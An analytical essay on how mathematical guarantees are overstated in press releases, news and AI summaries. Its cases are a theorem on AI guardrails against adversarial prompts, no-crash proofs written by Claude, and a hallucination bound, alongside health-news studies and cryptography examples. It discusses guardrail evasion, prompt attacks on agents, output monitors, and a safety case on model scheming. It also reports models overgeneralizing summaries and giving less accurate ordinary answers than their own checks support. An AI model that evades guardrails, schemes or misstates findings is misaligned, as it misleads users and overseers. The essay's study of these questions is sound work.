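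This statement is about how long a computer program must be to print the prompt. A short program can print "hello" a million times, but a program that prints a million random letters has to be roughly as long as the text, because the letters have no pattern.

Suppose the checker accepted a proof of this statement for some prompt, with n set at a million bits. Someone could then write a program that searches all the prompts the policy blocks and all possible proofs, in order of length, and prints the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. The number one million takes about 20 bits to write, and the rest of the program has a fixed length, say 100,000 bits. A program of about 100,020 bits would therefore print a prompt that, according to the accepted proof, no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker never accepts a proof of such a statement.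 Yet the statement is true of all but finitely many blocked prompts, because there are infinitely many of them and only finitely many programs of up to a million bits.

This part of the argument is standard. The paper then concludes that "there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy", which doesn't follow. By the paper's definition, the prompt x in the proof comes from the set that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". The checker can't establish how long a program must be to print x, but a filter can block x without that information.

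The theorem doesn't imply that every filter can be evaded, because it also holds for a filter that blocks every prompt. That filter has only one rule, and no prompt evades it. Every step of the proof applies to it, since the set of blocked prompts is infinite and the checker can't verify the statement about program length.

Such a filter is arguably useless, and the paper's definition of alignment also requires the system to process acceptable prompts. That requirement is reasonable for a guardrail, but the proof never uses it. Some less drastic filters are perfect too. If a policy forbids a prompt exactly when it contains a phrase from a fixed list, a simple program can block exactly those prompts, and the proof also applies to that program.

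Real models accept prompts only up to a certain length, so the paper adds a second theorem for finite prompts. In one of the two cases in its proof, programs of length n or less can print every blocked prompt, so the statement about program length is false. The checker correctly doesn't verify it, and the paper counts the theorem as "satisfied", although the theorem was supposed to show that there is a *true* statement the checker would fail to verify. When the number of possible prompts is finite, a complete list of the forbidden ones would also be a perfect filter in principle. Nobody could build that list because, as Vassilev notes, there aren't enough resources on Earth to go through all the prompts.

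### What does hold about guardrails

The conclusion may still be close to the truth for other reasons. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove a related result about guards, which filter a model's outputs. A guard should block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. A guard that blocks everything meets only the first requirement. If the model can produce any finite text, a guard that meets both exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always tell whether a text violates it.

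The proof is short. If the policy is decidable, the algorithm that decides it is the perfect guard. Conversely, if a perfect guard exists, anyone can check whether a given text is forbidden: they search for a prompt that makes the model produce that text, then see whether the guard blocks it. This always gives an answer, so the policy is decidable. If a guard made only finitely many mistakes, a list of exceptions would make it perfect. Every guard for an undecidable policy therefore makes infinitely many mistakes.

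A guardrail can check any text against a list of banned phrases, but no algorithm can correctly judge every text under an idealized policy that depends on whether the text is true, or on what a program does when run. For such policies, "no guardrail is perfect" is a theorem, provided that "perfect" means blocking every violation and allowing everything else, and that there is no limit on the length of the text. Amer and colleagues add that infinitely many mistakes can still be a tiny share of ordinary use, and that their results give no positive lower bound on the average error. They also show that a monitor that sees each action of a running program, and can stop it, can exactly enforce a ban on a list of harmful actions.

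Measuring how often current guardrails fail requires experiments. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded nearly every time. This result is better evidence of weakness in current systems than either theorem, though it doesn't show that the weakness is permanent.

### From the paper to the news

The NIST press release of June 9, 2026 doesn't mention program length. It quotes Vassilev as saying that "no finite set of guardrails" is universally robust against adversarial prompts. This allows for a different prompt to defeat each set of guardrails, which is better than the paper's wording, which suggests that some prompts beat every policy at once. But the release also presents the claim as the proof's result, so readers can no longer see that it is an interpretation of the theorem.

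The release also mixes up what can be proved with what is true. Vassilev says in one sentence that nobody can ever claim to be robust against all attacks, and in the next that some prompt will always be able to get through. A result in the style of Gödel could support at most the first claim, because a system might be robust even if nobody could prove it.

According to the headline, the proof "supports" a change to continuous monitoring and updating. If the theorem ruled out every finite set of guardrails, it would rule out the updated ones too, since each update produces another finite set. Vassilev's actual argument for updating is sensible, but it is practical and doesn't depend on the theorem. An attack that worked against the old rules may fail against the new ones, and with enough effort defenders can make new attacks require more resources than most attackers have.

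The release did keep the important caveat that the proof contains no recipe for attackers and leaves room to harden systems until they are difficult to exploit. CADE Project's *NIST study questions limits of fixed AI safety guardrails* repeats it, reporting that the findings do not imply that AI systems cannot be secured. Even this careful report attributes to the study the claim that attackers can keep devising new prompts, although the proof gives no method for finding one. Zorz's *NIST mathematical proof shows AI guardrails can never be fully secure* stays close to the release, and because its headline includes the word "fully", it does not say that guardrails are worthless.

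Several companies and writers with something to sell went further. CovertSwarm, a security company, tells its readers that the finding is "not a risk assessment" but a mathematical proof. Tech Jack Solutions warns in *NIST Proof* that every compliance program built around a static rule set now has a "documented theoretical vulnerability" with the backing of a federal body. The newsletter Angles of Attack says that "AI is unsecurable through guardrails" and that "The argument is over." Its author teaches a threat-modeling course and calls the monitoring architecture taught there the only viable defense for deployed AI systems.

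The newsletter dropped "universally", which limited the claim to perfect protection. A lock that some burglar can open isn't universally robust, but it still keeps out most burglars. The unsupported step from program length to evasion was already in the paper, so a reporter who quoted the paper accurately would have repeated it.

### Proofs that programs don't crash

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 22, 2026) announced that Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, had used Claude to prove properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use.

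The work started from existing tests in Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which fuzzes libraries by running their code on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to some part of the library. Anthropic and Theorem turned the properties these tests check into statements that could be proved. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that for any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers build into the code). Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq verified them.

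Testing could never show this much, because the number of possible inputs under 64 MB has over 150 million digits and fuzzing can try only a vanishingly small fraction of those inputs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian report, says that Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One, in the library libexpat, was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The proofs total about 180 million lines. A compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed around 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction.

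But the property is narrow. A program that ignored its input and exited immediately would satisfy it, and so would a decompression library that always returned the wrong file. Ruling that out requires a specification of the correct output. OpenNET reports that in a separate case from the same project, Claude used the published standard for zlib, a compression format, as the specification and proved that the Linux kernel's implementation conforms to it. Both results are "formal verification", but the 239 other proofs show only that the code doesn't crash, not that its output is correct.

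The guarantee also covers only what the tests reach, so it excludes any function that no test calls. EconoTimes adds that the proofs treat each program as running in a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on a model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. Most laptops and phones have other processors, so they run a different compiled program. Applying the result to them requires arguing that the compiler and the other machine introduce no new errors, which is plausible for many bugs but isn't part of the theorem.

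The version of the code matters too. Claude patched bugs during the work, so someone who downloaded one of the 123 libraries before the work began may not have the code that the proof is about. Anthropic is publishing proofs for the targets that needed no changes, along with specifications for targets it couldn't prove.

### How the headlines described the proofs

Anthropic's post has a chapter on limitations, but its opening paragraph is much broader. It says that "we need ways to prove that code is free of bugs", that formal verification could provide this guarantee, and that AI has removed the cost that made verification impractical. Each claim is defensible because the passage describes a goal, but together they suggest that Claude can now prove software free of bugs, which the no-crash proofs don't show. The post's summary more carefully refers to "security properties in the compiled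 code".

The headline of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, says that the purpose was to "verify 123 open source libraries". The summary below it restores the phrase "security properties", which the headline omits. In Brazil, the headline of Rockweew (2026), *Claude da Anthropic gera 180 milhões de linhas de prova*, says that the proofs serve to "guarantee secure code automatically" (in translation). This broadens the claim from not crashing to being secure, and from the libraries to code in general.

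The next table compares the titles and summaries. For OpenNET it uses the first two paragraphs.

| Source | Property | What it covers | Input limit | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "security properties" | compiled code of 123 libraries | not given | not given |
| Smith | "security properties" | compiled code of 123 libraries | not given | not given |
| Rockweew | "secure code" | code in general | not given | not given |
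| OpenNET | no memory errors or failures | 123 libraries | 64 MB | RISC-V |
| EconoTimes | no crashes | entry points across 123 libraries | under 64 MB | modeled RISC-V and Linux |

OpenNET's version is partly weaker and partly stronger than the theorem. Its first paragraph mentions only memory errors, though the proofs rule out failed assertions too. It also credits the libraries as a whole with a property that was proved only for particular ways of calling them.

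In under 200 words, EconoTimes kept all these limits and added that the proofs don't rule out other bugs in the libraries. Its headline has 10 words and Smith's has 13, so lack of space can't explain why "entry points" became "libraries".

The total of 180 million lines suits a headline but doesn't show how much was proved. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, gives a different figure, "a billion lines", for what appears to be the same project, perhaps because he counts something else. Keles, a researcher who is very optimistic about formal verification, says that people mean many different things by "formally verified" and that hearing the phrase doesn't fill him with confidence that a system is correct.

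### The hallucination theorem

Language models sometimes generate confident falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. In September 2025, Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech published *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which contains a lower bound on how often certain models make errors.

The bound connects writing answers to judging them. Let V be the set of valid answers and E the set of plausible but wrong ones. Imagine a quiz in which half of the answers come from the training data, all of them valid, and half are random picks from E. The model's own probabilities can serve as a judge: an answer counts as valid if the model would produce it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of wrong answers. Let q be the share of the quiz that this judge gets wrong. If the model writes answers itself, its error rate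 satisfies

error rate ≥ 2q − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model produces answers above the threshold and how often such answers occur in the training data.

The judge can make two kinds of mistake. It can accept a wrong answer, which happens only when the model gives that answer a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, so the model generates such errors at least as often as they appear in the quiz. It can also reject a valid answer. If many valid answers in the training data fall below the threshold, a calibrated model must produce below-threshold answers about as often. Valid answers below the threshold have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest of the below-threshold output is errors. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of mistake can occur in only half of the quiz.

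For example, if the judge gets 10% of the quiz wrong, a perfectly calibrated model's error rate is at least 20% minus the small term |V|/|E|. For a question about someone's birthday, with one right date and 364 wrong ones, that term is about 0.3%.

The paper also covers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. A base model has only learned to imitate text and hasn't yet been trained to be an assistant. The intuition is that when many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all, and the model can only guess those.

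One error-free model described in the paper answers "I don't know" to every question. This is consistent with the theorem because the model is badly miscalibrated. It always gives a response that is rare in the training data, so δ is close to 1 and the bound no longer rules out an error rate of zero. A more useful example from the paper is a system that looks up answers in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise says that it doesn't know. The theorem therefore shows only that calibrated base models must make errors when valid answers are hard to tell from invalid ones, not that all language models must.

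Much of the paper explains why later training doesn't remove the errors. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, so a model trained for high scores learns to guess. The paper proposes stating a confidence target in the question. With a target of 90%, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and "I don't know" earns nothing. Answering then raises the average score only if the model is more than 90% sure. A model that is 60% sure would lose 3 points on average by answering (0.6 − 0.4 × 9).

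### "Mathematically inevitable"

When OpenAI announced the paper, it listed the claim that hallucinations are inevitable as a common misconception and said that models can abstain when they are uncertain. Two weeks after the paper came out, Computerworld ran the opposite claim under the headline *OpenAI admits AI hallucinations are mathematically inevitable, not just engineering flaws*. Swain (2025) reports that language models "will always produce hallucinations" because of constraints that better engineering cannot solve. The article omits the restriction to calibrated base models, and "admits" makes a conditional theorem sound like a confession.

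The article did include material at odds with its headline. Briefly, which ran an extract under the same headline, quotes the researchers' remark that models guess "instead of admitting uncertainty", which implies that they could admit it. Evotek's *OpenAI Confirms AI Hallucinations Are Mathematically Unavoidable* repeats their view that training and testing "reward guessing over acknowledging uncertainty". It also mentions the proposed confidence targets, but says that the mathematics makes it impossible to eliminate hallucinations completely. A model could in fact eliminate them by abstaining often enough, but it would answer fewer questions, and the theorem doesn't cover whether anyone would want to use it.

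Mind Matters' *AI Will Keep Hallucinating, says OpenAI* (2025) cites Computerworld and attributes to OpenAI the claim that there is "no way that AI will ever stop" hallucinating. It widens the claim from "large language models" to "AI" and attributes it more directly to OpenAI. A library guide from Illinois Tech cites both the paper and Computerworld, and tells students that "we now know" hallucinations are inevitable, even if they may become rarer. It then advises them to check facts, which is good advice whether or not hallucinations are inevitable, so the overstatement does little harm here.

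ScienceAlert says the researchers prove the problem exists "even with perfect training data". That is correct if "perfect" means free of errors, as the theorem assumes, but not if it means complete, because a model trained on many mentions of every birthday wouldn't have to guess. Ukrainian News' *New OpenAI study shows why AI can get it wrong*, which cites ScienceAlert, says the errors are inevitable because AI predicts words one by one. But the bound compares probabilities of whole answers, so it would apply equally to a model that produced them in some other way.

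Journalists are not solely responsible for the word "inevitable". In November 2026, Georgia Tech's release *The Mathematics of AI Safety* reported that the study had appeared in *Nature* under a new title, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*. In the release, Vempala, one of the paper's authors, says that "Hallucinations are inevitable because LLMs are calibrated to a limited dataset". He names the two conditions that the headlines left out, calibration and incomplete data, but he also says that a model may "have to guess", which isn't true of a model that can abstain. The release also describes the group's remedy, "open rubrics" that give the model the rules for scoring its answers.

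OpenAI's announcement denied that hallucinations are inevitable, but Vempala, a co-author of the paper, later said that they are. Both statements are consistent with the theorem if OpenAI meant all possible models and Vempala meant calibrated ones. A reader who saw only the word "inevitable" could not tell which models were meant.

### How far three cases can go

These three results attracted attention partly because they suit dramatic headlines, so they can't be used to estimate how often restatements overstate a guarantee. The news reports are also not independent. The reports in Briefly, Evotek and Mind Matters all drew on Computerworld's, so the four are closer to one misreading than to four separate ones.

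The sellers' versions of the guardrail theorem were among the strongest, which fits the idea that commercial interest encourages overstatement. But companies that sell security also have more reason than most to write about such a theorem, and three examples are too few to separate the two explanations. The texts also don't show what readers believed afterwards, or whether anyone bought a product or dropped a safeguard because of what they read.

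The cases show that some distortion begins with the researchers. Vassilev's paper draws a conclusion about evasion from a theorem about program length, Anthropic's post opens by mentioning code "free of bugs", and Vempala calls hallucinations inevitable. Catching the first of these requires reading the proof, because the news report, the press release and the researchers' own summary all make the same claim.

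## Measured overstatement in press releases, news and machine summaries

To measure how often retelling changes a claim, researchers need many texts and a fixed rule for comparing them. Most of this work concerns health research, where journal findings usually reach the news through a university press release.

### Health press releases and the news

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the journal articles behind them and 668 resulting news stories. They looked for three changes: more direct advice to readers, stronger causal claims from studies that had found only a correlation, and conclusions about humans from research on animals, cells or simulations.

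For causal claims they used a seven-point scale. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" is low on the scale, "might increase cancer risk" is higher, and "increases cancer risk" is at the top. They counted a press release or news story as exaggerated if its main claim was higher on the scale than the journal article's. Because the article was the baseline, the count excludes any overstatement in the article itself.

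| Type of claim | Press releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated, if the release did | News that exaggerated, if the release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Relevance to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Overall, 39% of the relevant news stories exaggerated a causal claim. If the link between press releases and news is entirely causal, correcting every release would reduce that to about 18%, and the remaining exaggeration would come from journalists. But some findings, such as a promising treatment in mice, may be tempting for both press officers and journalists to exaggerate, in which case more careful releases would make less difference.

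Exaggeration didn't clearly increase news coverage, either. Newspapers and websites covered 57% of the press releases with exaggerated causal claims and 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### A trial of reworded press releases

A randomised trial can separate the two explanations. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, received drafts of 312 press releases from nine British press offices. They randomly assigned each draft to receive causal claims that matched the evidence, an explicit statement about whether the study could show causation, both, or an irrelevant change such as "drink" in place of "beverage". The press offices could reject any suggestion. The researchers then coded 2,257 news stories.

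Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories in the groups assigned to reworded claims, compared with 52% in the other groups. For the main claims in the text, the figures were 62% and 60%, a difference that could be due to chance. These results only weakly support a causal effect, but the test was also weak because the two sets of press releases ended up so similar. Among releases about observational studies, 91% of main claims were suitably cautious with the intervention and 82% without it. Press offices had rejected many suggestions and had also become more cautious on their own. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) describes the same shift after the 2014 study.

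When Adams and colleagues instead compared press releases by their final wording, the difference was much larger. News headlines matched the evidence in 60% of stories when the release's headline did, and in 32% when it didn't. That comparison doesn't use the random assignment, so the alternative explanation applies to it too.

News stories rarely include a caveat that the press release omits, and they usually drop one that it includes. When a press release stated whether the study could show causation, 20% of the news stories did too. When it didn't, under 1% did. The randomised comparison is consistent with this. The intervention raised the share of releases with such a statement from 17% to 40%. If a fifth of stories repeat the statement, the share in the news should rise by about 5 points. It rose from 10% to 15%, though a difference of that size could still be chance. The trial found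 no sign that caveats reduced a press release's coverage.

### Summaries by language models

Many people now get research summaries from chatbots. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles.

In the study, a text counted as "generalized" if its conclusions had at least one of three features: a result in the present tense, a recommendation to act, or a generic, which is a statement about a whole category without a word such as "some" or "75%" (for example, "parental warmth is protective"). According to one abstract, a weekly dose of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo for 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In LLaMA 3.3's summary, the drug was "an effective and safe treatment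 option" for such patients, with no mention of the dose, the comparison or the duration.

The newer models summarized 100 abstracts from medical journals, 20 of which were already generalized. The table shows how many summaries were generalized after a simple request and after one with an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
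| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original texts, and they recommend Claude for summaries. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet doubled the number of generalized texts and produced only one fewer than ChatGPT-4.5, which they list among the models that overgeneralize. With only 100 abstracts, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that there was none.

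The results depend heavily on the choice of journals. Of the 100 abstracts from general science journals, 88 were already generalized, so the models could add few more. GPT-4 Turbo raised the count from 20 to 50 on the medical abstracts, but only from 88 to 91 on the general science ones. Leading medical journals prefer to report results in the past tense, and the study partly measured summaries that departed from this convention.

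The paper compares only 600 of its 4,900 machine summaries with human writing. Three models (GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek) wrote the 600 from the 100 full articles, and the human summaries came from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts write for other experts. The paper reports that the models' summaries were "almost 5 times as likely" to be generalized, but this is a ratio of odds, which exaggerates the difference when an outcome is common. For LLaMA 3.3 on the medical abstracts, the same type of calculation gives "39 times", while the count rose from 20 to 89, or about four and a half times. The experts also had little reason to exaggerate, so the result doesn't show that models exaggerate more than university press offices do.

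Coverage of this study also overstated its findings. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* applied the fivefold figure to all 4,900 summaries and to Llama, which wasn't in the human comparison. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* replaced "broader than the original" with "inaccurate".

Asking models for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a generalized summary, though the plausible range is from a 10% increase to more than a tripling. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may backfire, like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. They tried only one wording, though it seems to have helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Lowering the temperature (which controls how random a model's output is) to zero cut the odds of a generalized summary by 76%.

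Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that what counts as a mistake depends on the summary's purpose. A patient who asks about coffee probably wants to know its general effects, rather than its effects on the participants in one trial. Peters and Chin-Yee agree that broad statements can be justified, but they didn't check whether the ones they counted were. Their count measures departure from the source, which is a fair test of a summary but doesn't show how many of the broader claims are false.

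### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated this count on the leading models of 2026. A small study, *Faithful by Design* (2026), had one annotator score 51 clinical trial summaries written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The summaries scored worst on unsupported claims, averaging 1.55 on a scale from 1 (clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful).

The best evidence on current models comes from a different task. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) took 40 research questions from newly accepted papers, hid those papers, and asked models whether anyone had studied the questions. When the models described an earlier paper as answering a question fully or almost fully, they were wrong in 34 of 43 cases. When asked separately to check the same papers, they rejected 31 of those 34 claims. They could evidently recognize most of the missing conditions,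 but didn't do so when writing an ordinary answer.

This gap may not close as models improve. GPT-6 Astra classified 98% of the questions as unstudied when it had to answer yes or no, but only 8% of its ordinary answers made this clear. Across 22 models, the more capable ones classified questions more accurately but had larger gaps between their classifications and their ordinary answers. Telling models to give their classification first raised the share of clear answers from 52% to 63% across six systems. Assembling the answer from the model's own separate checks raised it to 92%. Zyskind didn't test summaries, but if the same holds for summaries of guarantees, checking each condition separately would help more than a general request for accuracy.

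### How people and models read generics

A generic claim does less harm if readers supply the missing limits themselves. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 192 laypeople (people without a graduate degree) and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees to rate 18 research conclusions. Each conclusion appeared as a generic ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". The researchers also collected 50 responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

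On a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people", psychologists rated the generics about 0.3 points narrower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them about 0.5 points narrower. Ratings from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek were broader than laypeople's, by about 0.3 and 0.5 points. The differences are modest, but they mean a scientist who writes a generic may intend a narrower claim than the public understands.

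Across all groups, the past tense made conclusions seem narrower and slightly more credible, but it narrowed psychologists' readings by about half a point more than laypeople's. It therefore works less well for laypeople, who need it most. Hedged conclusions seemed narrower but less credible. When asked how best to report a finding, 64% of the human participants chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the generic statement, while ChatGPT-5 chose the generic statement most often (52%).

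### Samples and assumptions

The phrases "in this sample" and "under these assumptions" limit a claim, and deleting either one makes the claim broader as well as shorter and easier to read. For example, "statins reduced heart attacks in these patients" becomes "statins reduce heart attacks", and "calibrated base models must make errors" becomes "language models must make errors".

A result from a sample gives some support to the broader claim, and more if the sample is representative, but a proof gives no support outside its assumptions. Anthropic's no-crash proofs cover inputs under 64 MB and imply nothing about an input of 65 MB, though an engineer may have other reasons to expect that it won't cause a crash. In security, attackers also look for cases where an assumption is false, whereas patients don't seek out the circumstances in which a drug fails.

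Generics also allow exceptions. "Statins reduce heart attacks" can be true even though some people who take statins still have heart attacks. If somebody restates the no-crash result as "these libraries don't crash", a reader may take this to mean they rarely crash. The restatement is then too strong, because it drops the limits on inputs and entry points, and too weak, because the proof allows no exceptions within those limits.

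The coding scheme for health research would miss most of these changes. Mathematicians write theorems in the present tense and without hedges, so a theorem and an overstatement of it can look the same to someone coding tense and quantifiers. The coder would have to check each restatement against a list of the theorem's assumptions to see which ones were left out.

Even the printed theorem may not state all its assumptions. According to *AIProver* (2026), plain-language theorems often leave assumptions implicit, such as that a set is not empty. *Paper2Lean* (2026), a project that translates research papers into the proof checker Lean, gives an example from 2003 in which the proof uses two conditions missing from the theorem's statement: that the problem has a solution, and that successive steps of the algorithm get ever closer together. Someone who copied that theorem word for word would claim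 more than the printed proof supports.

### Counts for theorems and AI safety claims

There seems to be no published count of how often non-specialists strengthen or weaken mathematical guarantees, or claims about AI safety, when they retell them. The work involved may be one reason. Sumner and colleagues' coders needed three to four hours for each press release with its article and news stories, even though they did not have to understand any proofs.

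The closest count for theorems comes from *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well AI systems restate 227 textbook statements in Lean code. Lean can check that a statement is well formed, but not that it keeps the textbook's meaning. An agent based on GPT-5.2 produced well-formed code for 87.2% of the statements, but human reviewers confirmed that the meaning had changed in at least 23.8% of all 227.

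One of the statements was that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The Lean version didn't require the matrices to be invertible, and Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition of the translated theorem but doesn't contain the identity, so the translation is false.

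Newer models do far better. Using a review process that itself relied on AI models, Zhang and colleagues found one such error for GPT-6 Astra and three for Claude Opus 5.5, though they reviewed only the translations that an automatic judge had rejected. These results come from precise textbook statements and a formal language in which every condition must be written down. News reports and sales brochures have no such requirement, so the low error rates may not carry over to them.

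For AI research in general, *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) scored 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 conference papers against the evidence in the same papers. AI models did the scoring and agreed reasonably well with two human evaluators on a sample of 30 claims. The study measures overstatement by researchers, before anyone else retells the result, and doesn't separate theorems from experiments. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) reports that sensational words in abstracts at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rose from 1.10 to 1.69 per 100 words between 2015 and 2024, though an abstract can use such words and still state a theorem correctly.

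For AI safety, *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes a 2024 audit by the Center for AI Safety that compared safety claims with the evidence behind them. The audit covered benchmarks and didn't follow claims from one text to the next. One individual example is a Google DeepMind safety case about whether a model could cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that the abstract calls the model "almost certainly incapable" of this, while the main claim in a diagram is that it "could not" cause severe harm. The diagram's claim also omits scheming, so taken literally it includes harm from people misusing the model. The reviewers believe the broader scope was intentional, since DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm in any case.

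## How engineers have misread proofs in cryptography

Nobody seems to have counted misread theorems in cryptography either, but the field has case histories in which the proof is public and the outcome is known. These cases let us distinguish two kinds of failure that look alike from outside. Users may read too much into a true theorem, or the theorem may be false, so that even a perfect restatement misleads.

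### Sweet32 and the birthday bound

A block cipher encrypts data in pieces of a fixed size. The older ciphers Triple DES and Blowfish use 64-bit blocks, while AES, the US standard since 2001, uses 128-bit blocks. For longer messages, software has often used cipher block chaining (CBC), which mixes each piece of the message with the previous encrypted block before encrypting it. In *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (1997), Bellare, Desai and colleagues proved that CBC hides messages if the cipher is sound, except for an error term that grows with the square of the amount of data encrypted.

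The square comes from counting pairs. Encrypted blocks should look like random n-bit strings, so any two of them match with probability 1/2^n. Among q blocks there are q(q − 1)/2 pairs, and the chance of at least one match is no more than the sum of the chances for all the pairs:

q(q − 1)/2 × 1/2^n ≈ q²/2^(n+1).

The birthday bound follows from the same arithmetic that makes 23 people enough for a better than even chance that two share a birthday. Because the encrypted blocks are chained, anyone who sees two equal ones can work out how the two underlying pieces of the message differ, so someone who already knows one piece learns the other.

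For a cipher with 64-bit blocks, the bound reaches 2^64/2^65, or one half, after 2^32 blocks (about 4.3 billion), which hold only 34 gigabytes. The actual chance of a match at that point is about 39%. With 128-bit blocks, the bound for the same number of blocks is 2^64/2^129 = 2^−65, about 1 in 37 quintillion.

Engineers tend to judge a cipher by the length of its key, and triple DES has a nominal key of 168 bits, longer than the shortest AES key. But the birthday bound doesn't depend on key length. Many products did not limit how much data they encrypted under one key, although the proof had been public for almost twenty years.

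In 2016, Bhargavan and Leurent showed the consequences with an attack they named Sweet32, described in *On the Practical (In-)Security of 64-bit Block Ciphers*. They recovered a login cookie from a web connection that used triple DES after capturing 610 gigabytes in about 30 hours, though they had expected to need 785 gigabytes. A similar attack on OpenVPN, a program for private network connections that used Blowfish by default, took 705 gigabytes and under 19 hours. The attacker needs a match between a known piece and a secret piece, and most matches are not of this kind, so one match isn't enough. By the formula above, 785 gigabytes should contain between 250 and 300 matches.

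The attack required the victim's browser to send traffic over one connection for more than a day, and only 1 or 2% of web connections still used triple DES. Standards bodies acted anyway. NIST had allowed 2^32 blocks per triple DES key, the point at which the bound reaches one half, so the official limit had been as loose as those in products. In 2017 NIST cut the limit to 2^20 blocks, about 8 megabytes, which lowers the bound to 1 in 34 million. It later disallowed triple DES for new encryption after 2023.

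### An asymptotic proof as a promise about one size

The theorem about CBC at least contained a formula that engineers could put numbers into, but the advice to engineers about the Blum-Blum-Shub generator left out the corresponding formula.

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long stream of bits that no efficient program can tell from random. Blum, Blum and Shub's 1986 design uses a number N that is the product of two large primes. It repeatedly squares a secret number, keeps the remainder after dividing by N, and outputs the last few bits of each remainder. Later proofs showed that any efficient program for telling the stream from random could be used to factor N efficiently. RFC 1750, a 1994 internet guideline, states that predicting the stream is provably as hard as factoring N if engineers take no more than log₂(log₂ N) bits per step, which allows 9 bits for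 a 768-bit N.

Koblitz and Menezes (2006) did the calculation in *Another Look at "Provable Security". II* for a 768-bit N, 9 bits per step, 10 million bits of output, and an attacker with a 1% edge over guessing. The loss in the reduction includes the eighth power of the edge divided by the number of output bits, which is 10^−72 here. The theorem therefore guarantees security only against attackers who use less than 2^−264 of a computing step. A usually tighter formula from Sidorenko and Schoenmakers gives a limit of −2^192 steps, so neither version excludes any attacker.

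The calculation shows that, at the recommended size, the proof doesn't support the claim that predicting the stream is as hard as factoring. It doesn't refute that claim or break the generator. The theorem describes what happens as N grows without limit, but the guideline restated it as a fact about any N an engineer might pick.

Koblitz and Menezes argued more broadly, in this and related papers, that the word "proof" suggests a certainty these results don't have and that "reductionist argument" would be more honest. Some theorists resented this. Goldreich's *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), a reply to the first paper in the series, argued that the critique rested on philosophical mistakes about what theoretical research does. Damgård's *A "Proof-Reading" of Some Issues in Cryptography* (2007) was more conciliatory and held that theorists and practitioners both misunderstand what proofs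 mean for real systems.

The defenders have a good case on some points, though these don't help an engineer choose N. A huge loss may come from the method of proof rather than the generator, and someone may later find a tighter argument. Even a loose reduction is evidence that the design has no gross structural flaw. The formulas that Koblitz and Menezes used also came from researchers in provable security, so the field had supplied the means to correct the guideline.

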